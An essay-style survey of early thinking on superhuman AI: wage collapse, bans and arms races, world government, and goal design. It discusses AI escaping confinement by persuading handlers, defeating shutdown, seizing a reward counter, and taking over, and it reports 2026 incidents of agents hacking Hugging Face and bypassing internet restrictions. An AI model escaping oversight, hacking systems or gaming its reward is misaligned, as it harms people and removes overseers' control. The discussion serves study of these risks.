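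Robotics researchers liked to compare workers to horses. Technology first helped horses, by giving them carriages to pull, and then replaced them with cars. *What about the horses* argues that the comparison fails because engines were perfect substitutes for horses, but AI is not a perfect substitute for people. It adds that people can use new technology, which horses cannot, and that people will own the AIs and spend some of the proceeds on things other people make. The last reason applies only to people who own AIs or sell to those who do.

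How closely machines can replace people matters more for wages than whether machines can run the economy alone. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* points out that capital might be able to produce everything without workers even if workers still added something of their own. A simple formula with this property is Y = (√K + √L)², where Y is output, K is capital and L is human labour. If nobody works, output is K, so the economy can run without people. But the wage is 1 + √(K/L), which rises as capital accumulates, while workers' share of output falls towards zero. With 100 units of capital per worker, the wage is 11 and workers receive 9% of output. With 10,000 units, the wage is 101 and they receive 1%.

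Hanson's simplest model rules this out by adding machine workers directly to human ones. Restrepo reached a conclusion in between, that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, meaning what that computing power could have produced elsewhere. Output in this model eventually rises in direct proportion to computing power, so each extra unit adds the same amount. A wage tied to a fixed number of units would therefore stop rising, but it would not keep halving as it does in Hanson's model. The wage would fall, though, if better software let a machine do the same job with less computing power.

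### An economy of copies

Hanson had reached the idea of collapsing wages four years earlier through a different argument. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) assumed that people would learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they understood intelligence well enough to design it. These copies, or uploads, would be workers with human skills and motives, but a factory could produce as many as people would pay for.

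His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which could start work at once without a childhood or law school. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose a copy needs $30,000 a year to repay the loan on its hardware, buy electricity and live at the lowest standard she would accept. If contract lawyers earn $100,000, copying continues until the added supply has pushed their pay down to about $30,000. Even if most uploads refused to take part, a few willing ones could supply the whole market. Many other lawyers would then lose their jobs, even though the total number of lawyers had risen.

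Hanson expected the lowest income uploads would accept to fall, because copying would favour those content with less. They would make more copies of themselves, and lenwould regard them as the best credit risks. After many rounds of copying, most uploads would descend from the few people most willing to work hard for little. He thought uploads would give up whatever did not make them more productive in the long run, but would not become as poor as possible, because an upload too poor to work well would earn less. According to *Racing Toward The Spike*, Hanson saw "very little chance" that people would refrain from using cheap copying in this way.

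Hanson expected ordinary people's wages to fall too, though not all at once. He thought janitors' jobs would be safe for longer than programmers' jobs because early uploads would lack good bodies. The same reasoning applies to software of any kind, and it has held up well, since by 2026 AI systems were writing a great deal of code but doing very little cleaning.

Hanson argued that total wealth would nevertheless rise and that almost everyone could be better off. Someone who owned shares in firms that lent money to uploads would receive part of the uploads' earnings and, he wrote, "could stop working, yet get richer and richer". An upload who refused to make copies could do the same. Hanson advised readers to prepare by saving more, diversifying their investments and finding ways to exchange part of their future wages for other assets.

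The advice is sound for people who have savings, but Hanson also expected most wealth to consist of people's ability to work. A young worker with no savings would have to sell a claim on future wages before buyers realised that wages would fall, because afterwards the claim would be worth very little. To help those who lost out, Hanson suggested taxing uploads and copies instead of banning them. He acknowledged in a note that, counted per upload, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

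Hanson thought delay would make the inequality worse. If hardware became very cheap before anyone made the first upload, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job before anyone else could compete. This is a reason to hurry unless people would use the extra time to spread ownership. Hanson doubted they would, because political systems had often failed to find such bargains.

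### Living without wages

Other writers expected mass unemployment but did not work out what would happen to wages. Good mentioned unemployment in 1962, alongside the overpopulation that would result from eliminating disease. He expected the main machines to design cheap, low-grade robots that would put people out of work. He proposed no remedy himself, but he expected the machines to suggest political and economic ones, and he thought they would have to do so to make up for "the problems created by their own existence".

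Directly after Good's essay in the same book, the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge made a brief proposal about unemployment. Being unemployed, he wrote, "is a harder job than most and should be rewarded accordingly". He thought that if unemployment paid well enough, people would gladly give up half their pay to have a job. Someone who received $60,000 for being unemployed would accept a job at $30,000, in effect paying $30,000 to work. Selfridge did not explain where the $60,000 would come from. His proposal is still useful because it separates two losses that are easy to confuse, the loss of income and the loss of the job itself. A generous payment replaces the income, but on Selfridge's account people would still miss the job.

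In his 1993 essay, Vinge saw unemployment as one of the signs that the Singularity was approaching. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, leaving truly productive work to a smaller and more elite part of humanity. This fits the middle of Hanson's ranking of jobs, where computers have taken the easier ones and the remaining workers are very productive. But Vinge ranked jobs by how much ability they require of people, while Hanson ranked them by how people compare with machines. A cleaner's job may therefore outlast an accountant's on Hanson's ranking, but not on Vinge's.

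Moravec's *The Age of Robots* (1993) gave the fullest account of how people might live. He expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while most people worked to amuse one another. But he noted that people who sell services can buy food only if somebody in farming or industry buys their services. As workers left those industries, money would collect there, and in the extreme case robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

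Unsold goods are unlikely to pile up in warehouses, as Moravec partly recognised, because firms stop making what they cannot sell and shareholders would still receive and spend profits. The more likely result is an economy arranged around a small group of owners, with everyone else competing to serve them, which he compared to a feudal estate. He thought a democratic majority would vote to change this.

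He described two ways to do it. James Albus, who led government research on automation, had suggested in the early 1980s giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec suggested using social security. The government would tax robot firms, pay the money out as pensions and gradually lower the retirement age "towards birth", until almost everyone was living on a pension. Under Albus's scheme, people could sell their stock and waste the money, while Moravec's would depend on every future government continuing to pay.

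Moravec's model for such a life was the Gulf states, where oil and foreign workers supported the citizens and most people seemed content. But robot firms, unlike oil fields, can move to countries with lower taxes. Moravec expected poorer countries to attract these firms by taxing them less, and communities that taxed too heavily to drive them away and lose the income. He concluded that people would learn to ask for less. Competition could push the tax much lower than he expected, perhaps below what the pensions cost, unless governments agreed on a minimum or taxed things that cannot move, such as land. Voters would also need enough power to make the firms pay.

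His timetable has proved less accurate than his economics. He expected general-purpose robots in factories, warehouses and offices between 2000 and 2010. He thought their successors would be used everywhere between 2010 and 2020 and might become the world's largest industry. Nothing like this had happened by 2026.

### How quickly could people absorb it?

All these schemes take time, because workers have to find other jobs and governments have to pass tax laws. In 1985 Solomonoff suggested there might be little time when he imagined a century of inventions arriving in a single year. At the 4.3% annual growth in Hanson's wage model, output multiplies about 75 times in a century. If output kept up with Solomonoff's inventions, it would grow that much in one year, doubling about every two months.

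Finney doubted that output would keep up. In the messages of Finney and colleagues, he predicted a "social shear", in which some people push ahead as fast as they can, others hang back, and still others try to hold society together. Hanson answered that there have always been more ideas than people could put to use, which addresses growth but not the shear. Slow adoption can hold down average growth while the gap between the fastest and slowest adopters widens. For example, a firm might automate its accounts in a month while a town in the same slowly growing economy takes ten years to retrain its clerks.

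Hanson's work on uploads gives the best account of why adoption is slow and what could speed it up. Hanson noted that uploads could quickly learn whatever is in books, but that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. At first those colleagues would be ordinary humans and the equipment would suit human speeds, so running an upload much faster would not be worth the extra hardware. As uploads became more common, communities of them could agree on a faster speed and work mainly with one another. They would then spend less time waiting for slower people and processes.

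The historical record therefore supports Hanson's reply to Finney only for an economy in which people adopt new technology. It provides little evidence about firms whose staff, suppliers and customers are mostly machines. Such firms would not have to wait for their staff to retrain, though they would still have to wait for construction, transport, physical experiments and any human customers.

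## Could it be stopped, and who would hold power?

If machines transformed the economy faster than people could adjust, governments might try to slow them down or forbid them, and novelists had already imagined laws against thinking machines. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge predicted that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He thought the economic, military or even artistic advantage from every advance in automation was so attractive that banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

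Even if people want the machine as much as Vinge says, laws might still stop it. Someone else can get it first only if they are able to build it and the law doesn't reach them. A ban in one country leaves its rivals free to go ahead, but a treaty that every capable country enforces does not. Even a ban that eventually fails may delay the machine by decades. Vinge's argument is much stronger against a ban in one country than against one that all capable countries enforce, though he meant it to cover both.

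Fear also matters more than he allowed, because a government that expects the machine to destroy everyone gains nothing by building it first. We can use invented numbers to work out when fear is enough to stop a race. Suppose two states each value winning at 100, neither building at 60, losing at 20 and everyone's destruction at 0. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The machine has a probability p of destroying everyone, whoever builds it.

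| A state's choice | Value if its rival holds back | Value if its rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 20(1 − p) |
| Build | 100(1 − p) | 60(1 − p) |

If the rival holds back, building is better only if p is below 40%. If the rival builds, building is better for any p below 100%, because holding back does not reduce the danger. This would change only if the race were so reckless that it cut the chance of survival to less than a third of what it would be with one builder. So fear can stop the race, but only if each state can tell whether the other has stopped.

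### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy's article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (Wired, 2000) covered genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots, because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that robots able to copy themselves would be only a small step further. He considered defensive shields but expected their side effects to be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. The only alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the search for certain kinds of knowledge. He believed that checking whether people complied would be difficult but possible.

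His best precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them without waiting for other countries, because it reasoned that they would take enormous effort to create but hostile countries and terrorists could then easily copy them. International treaties against biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. So a state can decide that being first would make it less safe, a possibility that Vinge's argument leaves out.

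When the United States gave up biological weapons, it already had nuclear weapons, so it lost little military power. The treaty banning biological weapons didn't stop the Soviet Union, which signed it and then ran a huge secret programme, as Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992. Nuclear weapons offered a much larger advantage, and Bill Joy acknowledged that restraint had failed there. Countries never adopted the plan for international control presented to the United Nations in 1946. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and both sides had tested hydrogen bombs by 1955. Later efforts to limit the number of countries with the bomb did better, and there are still fewer than ten. That is a considerable achievement, but similar success with self-improving machines would be little comfort if the first one were enough to change everything.

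Max More, who had commented on Vinge's essay in 1998, doubted in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group in the world from working on the new technologies. He pointed out that governments had failed to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, even though these are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" and thought that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

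Joy argued that a ban is harder to verify the more forbidden work looks like permitted work. Nuclear inspection was fairly easy because military and civilian uses were reasonably separate and anyone could measure the radioactivity from a test. But companies would develop the new technologies for ordinary customers, so inspectors would need access to private sites, computers and trade secrets on an "unprecedented scale". To make this acceptable, Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property. He also wanted scientists to adopt a strict ethical code and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

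He had in mind a system like the one for biological weapons. This is the weakest part of his proposal, because the biological weapons treaty has never had an inspectorate. The chemical weapons treaty, which has one, would have been a better model.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, accepted the dangers, which he had helped bring to Joy's attention, but disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He thought nobody could abandon a whole field such as nanotechnology, because it comes from miniaturisation in many separate projects, with no central effort to shut down. He wrote that trying would be "economic suicide" and would drive the work underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on it.

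He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. Engineers would agree not to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. They might also agree not to build self-copying machines that carry their own instructions. Each machine would then have to get its instructions from a secure central server, whose operators could prevent unwanted copying.

Kurzweil's economic objection applies only when one party gives up a technology and others don't, since nobody falls behind if everyone stops. His point about terrorists depends on how much equipment the work needs. A small laboratory might make a dangerous germ, but it could not build the data centres that train leading AI models. The narrower limits he proposed also suit nanotechnology better than AI. A machine can make useful goods without being able to reproduce in the wild, so its makers would lose little if that ability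 were banned. The runaway progress in AI that Good and Vinge described comes from an ability to do research better than people can, which is also what customers would pay for. Kurzweil gave no example of a limit on AI that would remove the danger and keep the product.

He cited computer viruses as evidence that people can manage such risks, estimating that their harm was much less than 0.1% of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that viruses are rarely deadly, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to a deadly threat. But defences against viruses improved because people survived each attack and learnt from it, which they could not do if a machine were deadly enough.

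The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him asking whether cars have, on balance, been good or bad for society. He saw no hope of judging inventions in advance if people cannot settle that question with hindsight. But Joy needed only to identify the few technologies with a serious chance of killing everyone, which is a narrower task than weighing all of a technology's effects, though still not an easy one.

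A decade later, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) took a position between Vinge's and Joy's. They expected the benefits of AI, and the advantage it gives competitors, to make a restrictive global treaty "difficult to enforce", a weaker claim than Vinge's. They concentrated on giving the machines benevolent motives, but they also wanted research into international cooperation, because the winner of an arms race might be whoever was most willing to trade safety for speed. Vinge had left room for both kinds of work. He thought people were still free to set the initial conditions of the Singularity, though, as with starting an avalanche, they might not know which nudge was right.

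### A world machine and its advice

Good did not want to stop the machines, and he hoped they might help to unite the world. In 1962 he wrote that sooner or later there should be only one, controlled by the United Nations, because several machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he suggested, the machines could meet at a "summit conference", perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

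It is unclear who would control this merger. Two machines that obeyed their own governments would join only if both governments wanted them to. If the machines joined on their own initiative, the governments would already have lost control, and Good did not explain how the United Nations would regain it. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), as Muehlhauser (2012) describes it, the two superpowers race to build superintelligent computers, and one of the machines improves itself until it takes control of the planet. Muehlhauser thought this scenario might be particularly likely.

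In 1970 Good suggested starting an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines. He also mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerised cooperation between countries. Nobody seems to have acted on the idea of an association at the time. The closest thing to it is the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found thirty years later.

Both Good and Solomonoff expected machines to advise on policy. Good thought the machines would be effective advisers if their suggestions were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He evidently did not expect people to judge the advice purely on its merits.

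Solomonoff saw advice from the machines as a way to cope with the flood of inventions they would produce. People had had decades to decide how to use nuclear energy and, in his opinion, had done badly. He suggested that machines could explain each new technology in terms people understand, and thought people would be foolish to use one they still couldn't understand. He also thought machines could predict the results of social action, subject to five limits.

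| Limit on prediction | How far better machines would help |
|---|---|
| The predictor's models are not the best possible | They could find better ones, but a better one still might always exist |
| Computing capacity is limited | They would have much more of it |
| Publishing a prediction can change what happens | Somebody would still have to decide what to publish |
| Quantum mechanics limits prediction | They could not remove this limit |
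| People can select the data or otherwise bias the process | Independent access to information would help, but people could still ask a biased question |

The third limit has the most to do with power. Solomonoff pointed out that when a prediction defeats itself, there may be no correct version to publish. Suppose drivers avoid a road if they hear it will be jammed and crowd onto it if they hear it will be clear, so that either forecast is wrong. A forecaster can sometimes avoid this by giving a number. If the number of drivers who come is 10,000 minus the published forecast, a forecast of 5,000 is correct. At least one correct number exists whenever the response stays within fixed bounds and changes smoothly with the forecast.

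When a prediction is self-fulfilling, several versions of it may be correct. A trusted machine could make a bank fail by announcing that it will, because depositors would withdraw their money, or help it survive by announcing that it is safe. In Solomonoff's own example, one prediction is that many people will be hurt and another is that nobody will be. He thought the machine would need "ethical guidelines" for choosing between them, or a human intermediary to decide which to publish. Whoever makes that choice is partly governing, because a machine that everyone believed could settle many events through its announcements, and so could anyone who controlled it.

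*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) gave a more general account of a world under one authority, which it called a "singleton". That authority can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. Good's machine would qualify only if no country could defy it. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces could also be a singleton. People might hardly notice some kinds, such as a superintelligent machine that guaranteed security and otherwise left them alone.

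A singleton's main attraction is that it could end arms races, because no state would have to guess whether its rivals were secretly arming. The main danger is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. People can leave a badly run state, its rivals can overtake it, and its reformers can copy a more successful neighbour. None of this would help if one bad government ruled the whole world. Bostrom thought such a government might last forever if surveillance and mind control let it suppress every internal challenge.

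He nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. One reason was the historical trend from bands of hunters to chiefdoms, city-states, nations and international organisations. But empires have also broken up, and the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193. Competition with outside enemies also probably explains much of the growth of states, and a world government would have no outside enemies.

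Bostrom's other main reason was that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could stop everyone else from catching up. This argument depends on whether one project can gain such a lead, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled.

### Races, wars and people left behind

In his 1998 replies, Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect, each convinced that being first means final victory. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race comes down to "final hours where very big chances are taken". Vinge thought this might be "a real extinction event". By contrast, he expected the use of weapons of mass destruction to do little to slow technical progress.

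The two states would race even if they were wrong about what the winner would gain. If progress were slow, the state behind could try to catch up or negotiate. But if it expected to lose everything within hours, it might skip its safety tests or attack its rival's laboratories. Vinge's argument against bans could make this more likely, because a government that believes somebody will build the machine anyway has less reason to seek an agreement and more reason to hurry.

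Hugo de Garis, in *The Artilect War*, expected a war over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects). He had been writing about the subject since a 1989 essay, published as *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), and in 2008 he was about to start an artificial-brain project in China. "Cosmists" would want to build artilects as the next step in evolution. "Terrans" would fear that artilects might see people as pests and exterminate them. "Cyborgs" would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans would regard them as no better than the Cosmists.

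De Garis agreed with Vinge about the force of competition. He expected artificial brains and robots to become the world's largest industry, and thought neither China nor the United States could risk letting the other get ahead in robot soldiers. But he expected the machines' opponents, the Terrans, to fight rather than give up. They would know that they could win only while the machines were still weak, so they would strike first, and they would be willing to kill millions of Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists would anticipate this and prepare for war. If de Garis was right, evidence that the machines were coming soon would make resistance more urgent, whereas Vinge thought resistance was pointless.

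His forecast of billions of deaths has much less evidence to support it. He extended a curve through three points: 1 million deaths in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. No war in the following sixty years had continued the curve, and the size of past wars cannot show that this dispute would cause another war.

De Garis also relied on votes he held after his talks, in which usually 40% to 60% of the audience favoured building artilects. He thought such an even split would make the conflict more bitter. Yet he noticed that most people were, like him, "highly ambivalent", and people who can see both sides are unlikely to start a war of extermination.

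Benford wrote in 1998 that most of humanity would not take part in the Singularity and would barely be aware of it, because a small group could move beyond view without affecting the rest. He also claimed that this group would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because sellers would notice if the group bought those necessities and everyone would notice if it took them by force.

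Sandberg said in the same exchange that differences between groups grow if technology improves faster than it spreads. Rich groups can afford the scientists and engineers who will make them richer. But others can read published research, trade for new products, or skip a generation of equipment. In Sweden, for example, mobile phones belonged almost entirely to the rich in the 1980s, but by the late 1990s they were common and no longer showed status.

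The effect of a delay depends on how fast the leader is growing. If output doubles every fifteen years, a country one year behind the leader produces about 95% as much. If output doubles every two months, as Solomonoff's century of inventions in one year roughly implies, a country one year behind produces one sixty-fourth as much. To produce 95% as much, it could be no more than about four days behind.

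Sandberg still doubted that any technology would give its first owner unlimited power. The owner would have to overcome every defence, including simple ones such as hiding, detect and prevent every competing project, and be willing to use its power despite desperate counterattacks. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, but it could not stop others from developing them. Sandberg expected superintelligence to have early prototypes and competing developers too, which would make it hard for one owner to get far enough ahead.

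Vinge replied that geography would matter less than in the past. New technology would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in older systems. He thought something like a "third world" might still exist, but spread through every country, perhaps "city block by city block", and that this would cause "acute social strains". The technology could be installed on any block, but the people living there would still need the money to buy it.

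### Pauses and agreements in 2026

In 2026, AI companies provided some direct evidence on whether fear can outweigh competition. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had since paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause, which the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) linked to an agent that had got round restrictions on its internet access during training.

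These pauses count against the strongest form of Vinge's premise, since a leading company gave up time in a competitive market because of what its own systems had done. They count much less against his conclusion that fear would not stop progress for good, because the first lasted two weeks and OpenAI intended to resume training after the second once it had better safeguards.

Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to match it. This is roughly what one would expect from Vinge's premise, since a company can admit evaluators without falling far behind but may lose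 its lead if it slows down alone.

Governments also avoided binding limits. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. No court can enforce the accord, so it does not show whether a ban would work.

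Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing government dialogue with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel could make Vinge's arms race less dangerous, because a state that can ask what happened is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. But neither state could confirm through talks alone that the other had stopped building. Inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from ordinary commercial computing, which is the kind of problem Joy described in 2000.

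## Why was the design of the first superhuman machine thought decisive?

If treaties and inspectors could not reliably stop people from building a superhuman machine, the kind of machine they built mattered a great deal. Several early writers thought people would get only one chance to choose. I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later machines, and a machine would presumably design successors that served its own goals. If the first one had a bad goal, its successors would have it too, and by the time people noticed, the machines might be too capable for anyone to correct.

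The argument that the first design is decisive depends on machines going quickly from human level to far beyond it. Suppose people need a month to notice a bad goal and replace the machine that has it. They would get about 120 attempts if the transition took ten years, but none if it took a week. The argument also depends on one project's machines being far ahead of all the others, because otherwise rivals could restrain a badly designed machine. Someone who expects a slow takeoff across many firms can accept the rest of the argument and still think that people could correct the first design later.

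A less obvious assumption is that machines pass on their goals accurately. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the goal has only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred redesigns. The first design would then matter much less, but this is little comfort, because machines would lose good goals as easily as bad ones. Anyone who thought the first design decisive therefore needed a reason to expect machines to preserve their goals, and Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro each offered one.

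### Docility, confinement and rules

Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Yet he promised a benefit only if the machine was "docile" enough to tell people how to control it. They would therefore have to trust the machine before they could control it, and a machine with a bad goal could give advice that sounded as helpful as a docile machine's.

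Good had put the requirement more directly in 1959. In a passage that lukeprog reprints, he wrote that the outcome might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he thought the obvious safeguard, switching off the power, might fail because the machine could influence the choice of its operators and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch its "motivation", "just as we should with politicians".

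By 1982 he was less sure that people could say what the machine's motivation should be. Philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years without settling it, so he suggested that people might build the machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. The designers would not need a complete theory of right and wrong, but they would have to make the machine honest at the first attempt.

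K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, thought people could use superhuman machines safely if they physically confined the machines or built rules into them, and examined the results before acting on them. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and doubted that either confinement or rules would work.

Vinge argued against relying on confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. If a master takes one minute to read a message, the prisoner has almost two years to plan the next. Vinge had "little doubt" that the prisoner would eventually offer helpful advice that also led to freedom.

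The comparison assumes that the masters act on advice they cannot check, but Drexler wanted them to check it. How well they could do this depends on what they ask. A mathematician can verify a proof she could never have found, but nobody can verify advice on running a country until they see its results. Confinement therefore looks more promising for a machine that answers narrow technical questions, although such a machine would be less useful.

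Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), agreed with Vinge. He thought a superintelligence that could communicate only by text might persuade its handlers to release it, and he mentioned "preliminary experimental evidence". The evidence came from a role-playing game in which Yudkowsky played the machine and kept the conversations private. It shows that one person can sometimes talk another into something, but it is of little use in judging any particular safeguard.

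Vinge objected to rules because he thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour the more dangerous model. His argument holds for rules that forbid something customers want. But customers also want a machine that does what they asked and no more, and a rule that achieves this could make the machine easier to sell.

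Vinge himself gave a reason to think that a benevolent machine need not be much weaker than one that is not benevolent. He called the idea of a willing servant a thousand times as capable as its owner "a wonderful one", because it could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. If so, looking after people would take little of the machine's time, and the difficulty would lie in designing it to do so.

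### Park benches and paperclips

In the 1998 exchange about Vinge's essay, Bostrom rejected the idea that intelligence leads to good goals by itself. If it did, nobody would need confinement or rules. He thought a superintelligence might have the sole purpose of turning the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible. Many people assume that a really intelligent being would see that such a goal is stupid, but Bostrom thought a tendency to "revolt" and adopt a worthier purpose was at most a law of human psychology, and perhaps not even that.

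The example separates skill in choosing means from the choice of ends. A machine that knows everything about making benches knows which wood lasts longest and how to mine asteroids for bolts, but none of this knowledge gives it a reason to stop making them. Some philosophers would object that anyone who understands what is right must be at least somewhat motivated to do it. If they are correct, a machine with perfect moral knowledge could not care only about making benches, but a machine that had never studied ethics still could.

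Bostrom also found it hard to imagine why anybody would choose to build such a machine. In 1998 he expected a superintelligence to have its creators' values unless someone made a serious mistake. In 2003 he gave more attention to that possible mistake. He changed his example from benches to paperclips, and said a well-meaning team could produce the paperclip machine by getting its goal system badly wrong. He also worried that the creators might deliberately build a machine to serve only themselves.

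In his 2003 paper, Bostrom gave a reason to expect that a superintelligence would keep its goals. A machine judges its options, including changing its goal, by the goal it has now. If its goal is X, adopting goal Y instead would usually make X less likely, so it will not do that. Bostrom compared it to a true friend, who would not choose to become somebody who wants to hurt you.

Bostrom limited this argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal. People may not have one, he noted, because their desires compete and change with circumstances. He favored giving the machine an explicit top goal, because a friendly machine would then stay friendly. But a machine built this way would also keep a mistaken goal, so a designer who was unsure of the goal might prefer a machine that let people change it.

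Bostrom answered such doubts by proposing to leave part of the problem to the machine. People could ask it to estimate how they would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence. Clumsy wording would then be less dangerous, because the machine would try to work out what the request meant. Like Good's 1982 proposal, this approach works only if the machine already has the goal of helping.

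He nevertheless wanted superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers such as nanotechnology used in war. Suppose, for illustration, that nanotechnology has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, superintelligence has a 20% chance, and a superintelligence that turns out well removes the danger from nanotechnology. The chance of survival is then 72% (0.9 × 0.8) if nanotechnology comes first and 80% if superintelligence does. Hurrying is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps the danger from superintelligence below 28%.

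### Yudkowsky changes his mind

In the 1990s Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence as soon as possible and worried little about its goals. He reasoned that if anything was truly worth doing, a superintelligence would discover it and do it. Bostrom rejected a similar view. Yudkowsky's reasoning fails if a machine can know what is right without caring about it. It also fails if right and wrong depend on what people care about, because a machine that did not share those concerns would have no reason to act on them.

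By 2001, Yudkowsky thought that the designers of the first superhuman machine had to make it benevolent, or "Friendly". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), he ruled out any safeguard that relied on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the machine improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could constrain the machine by force.

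He proposed designing the machine to follow what its programmers intended, even where they had described it wrongly. He imagined a planet where two factions both want fewer accidents but fight over whether driving on the left or the right prevents them. A Friendly traffic controller would treat fewer accidents as the goal and the choice of side as a belief to test. It would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, even if one of its programmers had the answer wrong.

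Yudkowsky used the same idea to answer a familiar story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into computers and kills everyone. He pointed out that the story alarms people because they all recognize the outcome as unfriendly. He suggested that if a machine fully understood that judgement, its designers might not have to compromise between safety and usefulness.

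Yudkowsky's design has the same weakness as the one in the park bench example. A machine could understand exactly what its programmers meant and still go on building computers, because understanding an intention is different from caring about it. The design works only if somebody has already made the machine care about intentions. It also matters whose intentions these are, since a machine that faithfully served a handful of programmers could be a disaster for everyone else.

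Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the machine should serve humankind as a whole. It would act on the wishes people would have if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for box B.

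The machine would extend this reasoning from one fact to everything people might learn, and from one person to everybody. It would act where the resulting wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted. The majority would not always prevail, because a weak and confused preference shared by 60% of humanity could give way to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky gave no formula for this, but if strengths simply added up, people in the minority would have to care more than six times as much as people in the majority.

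He did make the design cautious, requiring much more agreement for the machine to steer the world towards a particular future than to rule one out. The machine could heed a warning from people's wiser future selves even if their reasons made no sense to anyone today, but it should not follow a positive instruction without reasons that people today could understand. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, a young Friendly AI would call a programmer or shut itself down.

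This answer is more careful than a list of human values because it allows for people being wrong about what they want. But nobody can check the result. If the machine reports that a wiser humanity would abolish marriage, people cannot tell whether it reasoned well or made an error. Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem when he joked that one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets its waving leaves.

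He thought the hardest task was finding a form of goal that would not automatically lead the machine to wipe out humanity, rather than choosing a good goal. He considered keeping a goal fixed while the machine rewrote itself "relatively straightforward" in theory, although his institute was still publishing on obstacles to it nine years later.

In his main example, users press a reward button whenever the machine pleases them. Its designers want it to please people, but the button just adds to a stored total. While the machine is weak, pleasing people is the only way to raise the total, so it behaves well. Once it is powerful enough to change the number itself, it no longer needs the users, and it might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. Similarly, a machine trained to make people smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

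Yudkowsky (2006) was even gloomier in his draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. By then he thought the greatest danger was that people would believe too early that they understood AI. He argued that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia, so people could not predict what a machine would do by imagining themselves in its place.

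The chapter distinguishes philosophical failure, in which designers choose the wrong goal, from technical failure, in which the machine stops behaving as they expected once conditions change. Designers who programmed a machine to set up their favourite political system, and made everyone miserable, would have failed philosophically. The smile-maker is a technical failure, because it behaved as expected in training, when the only smiles it could produce were on people's faces.

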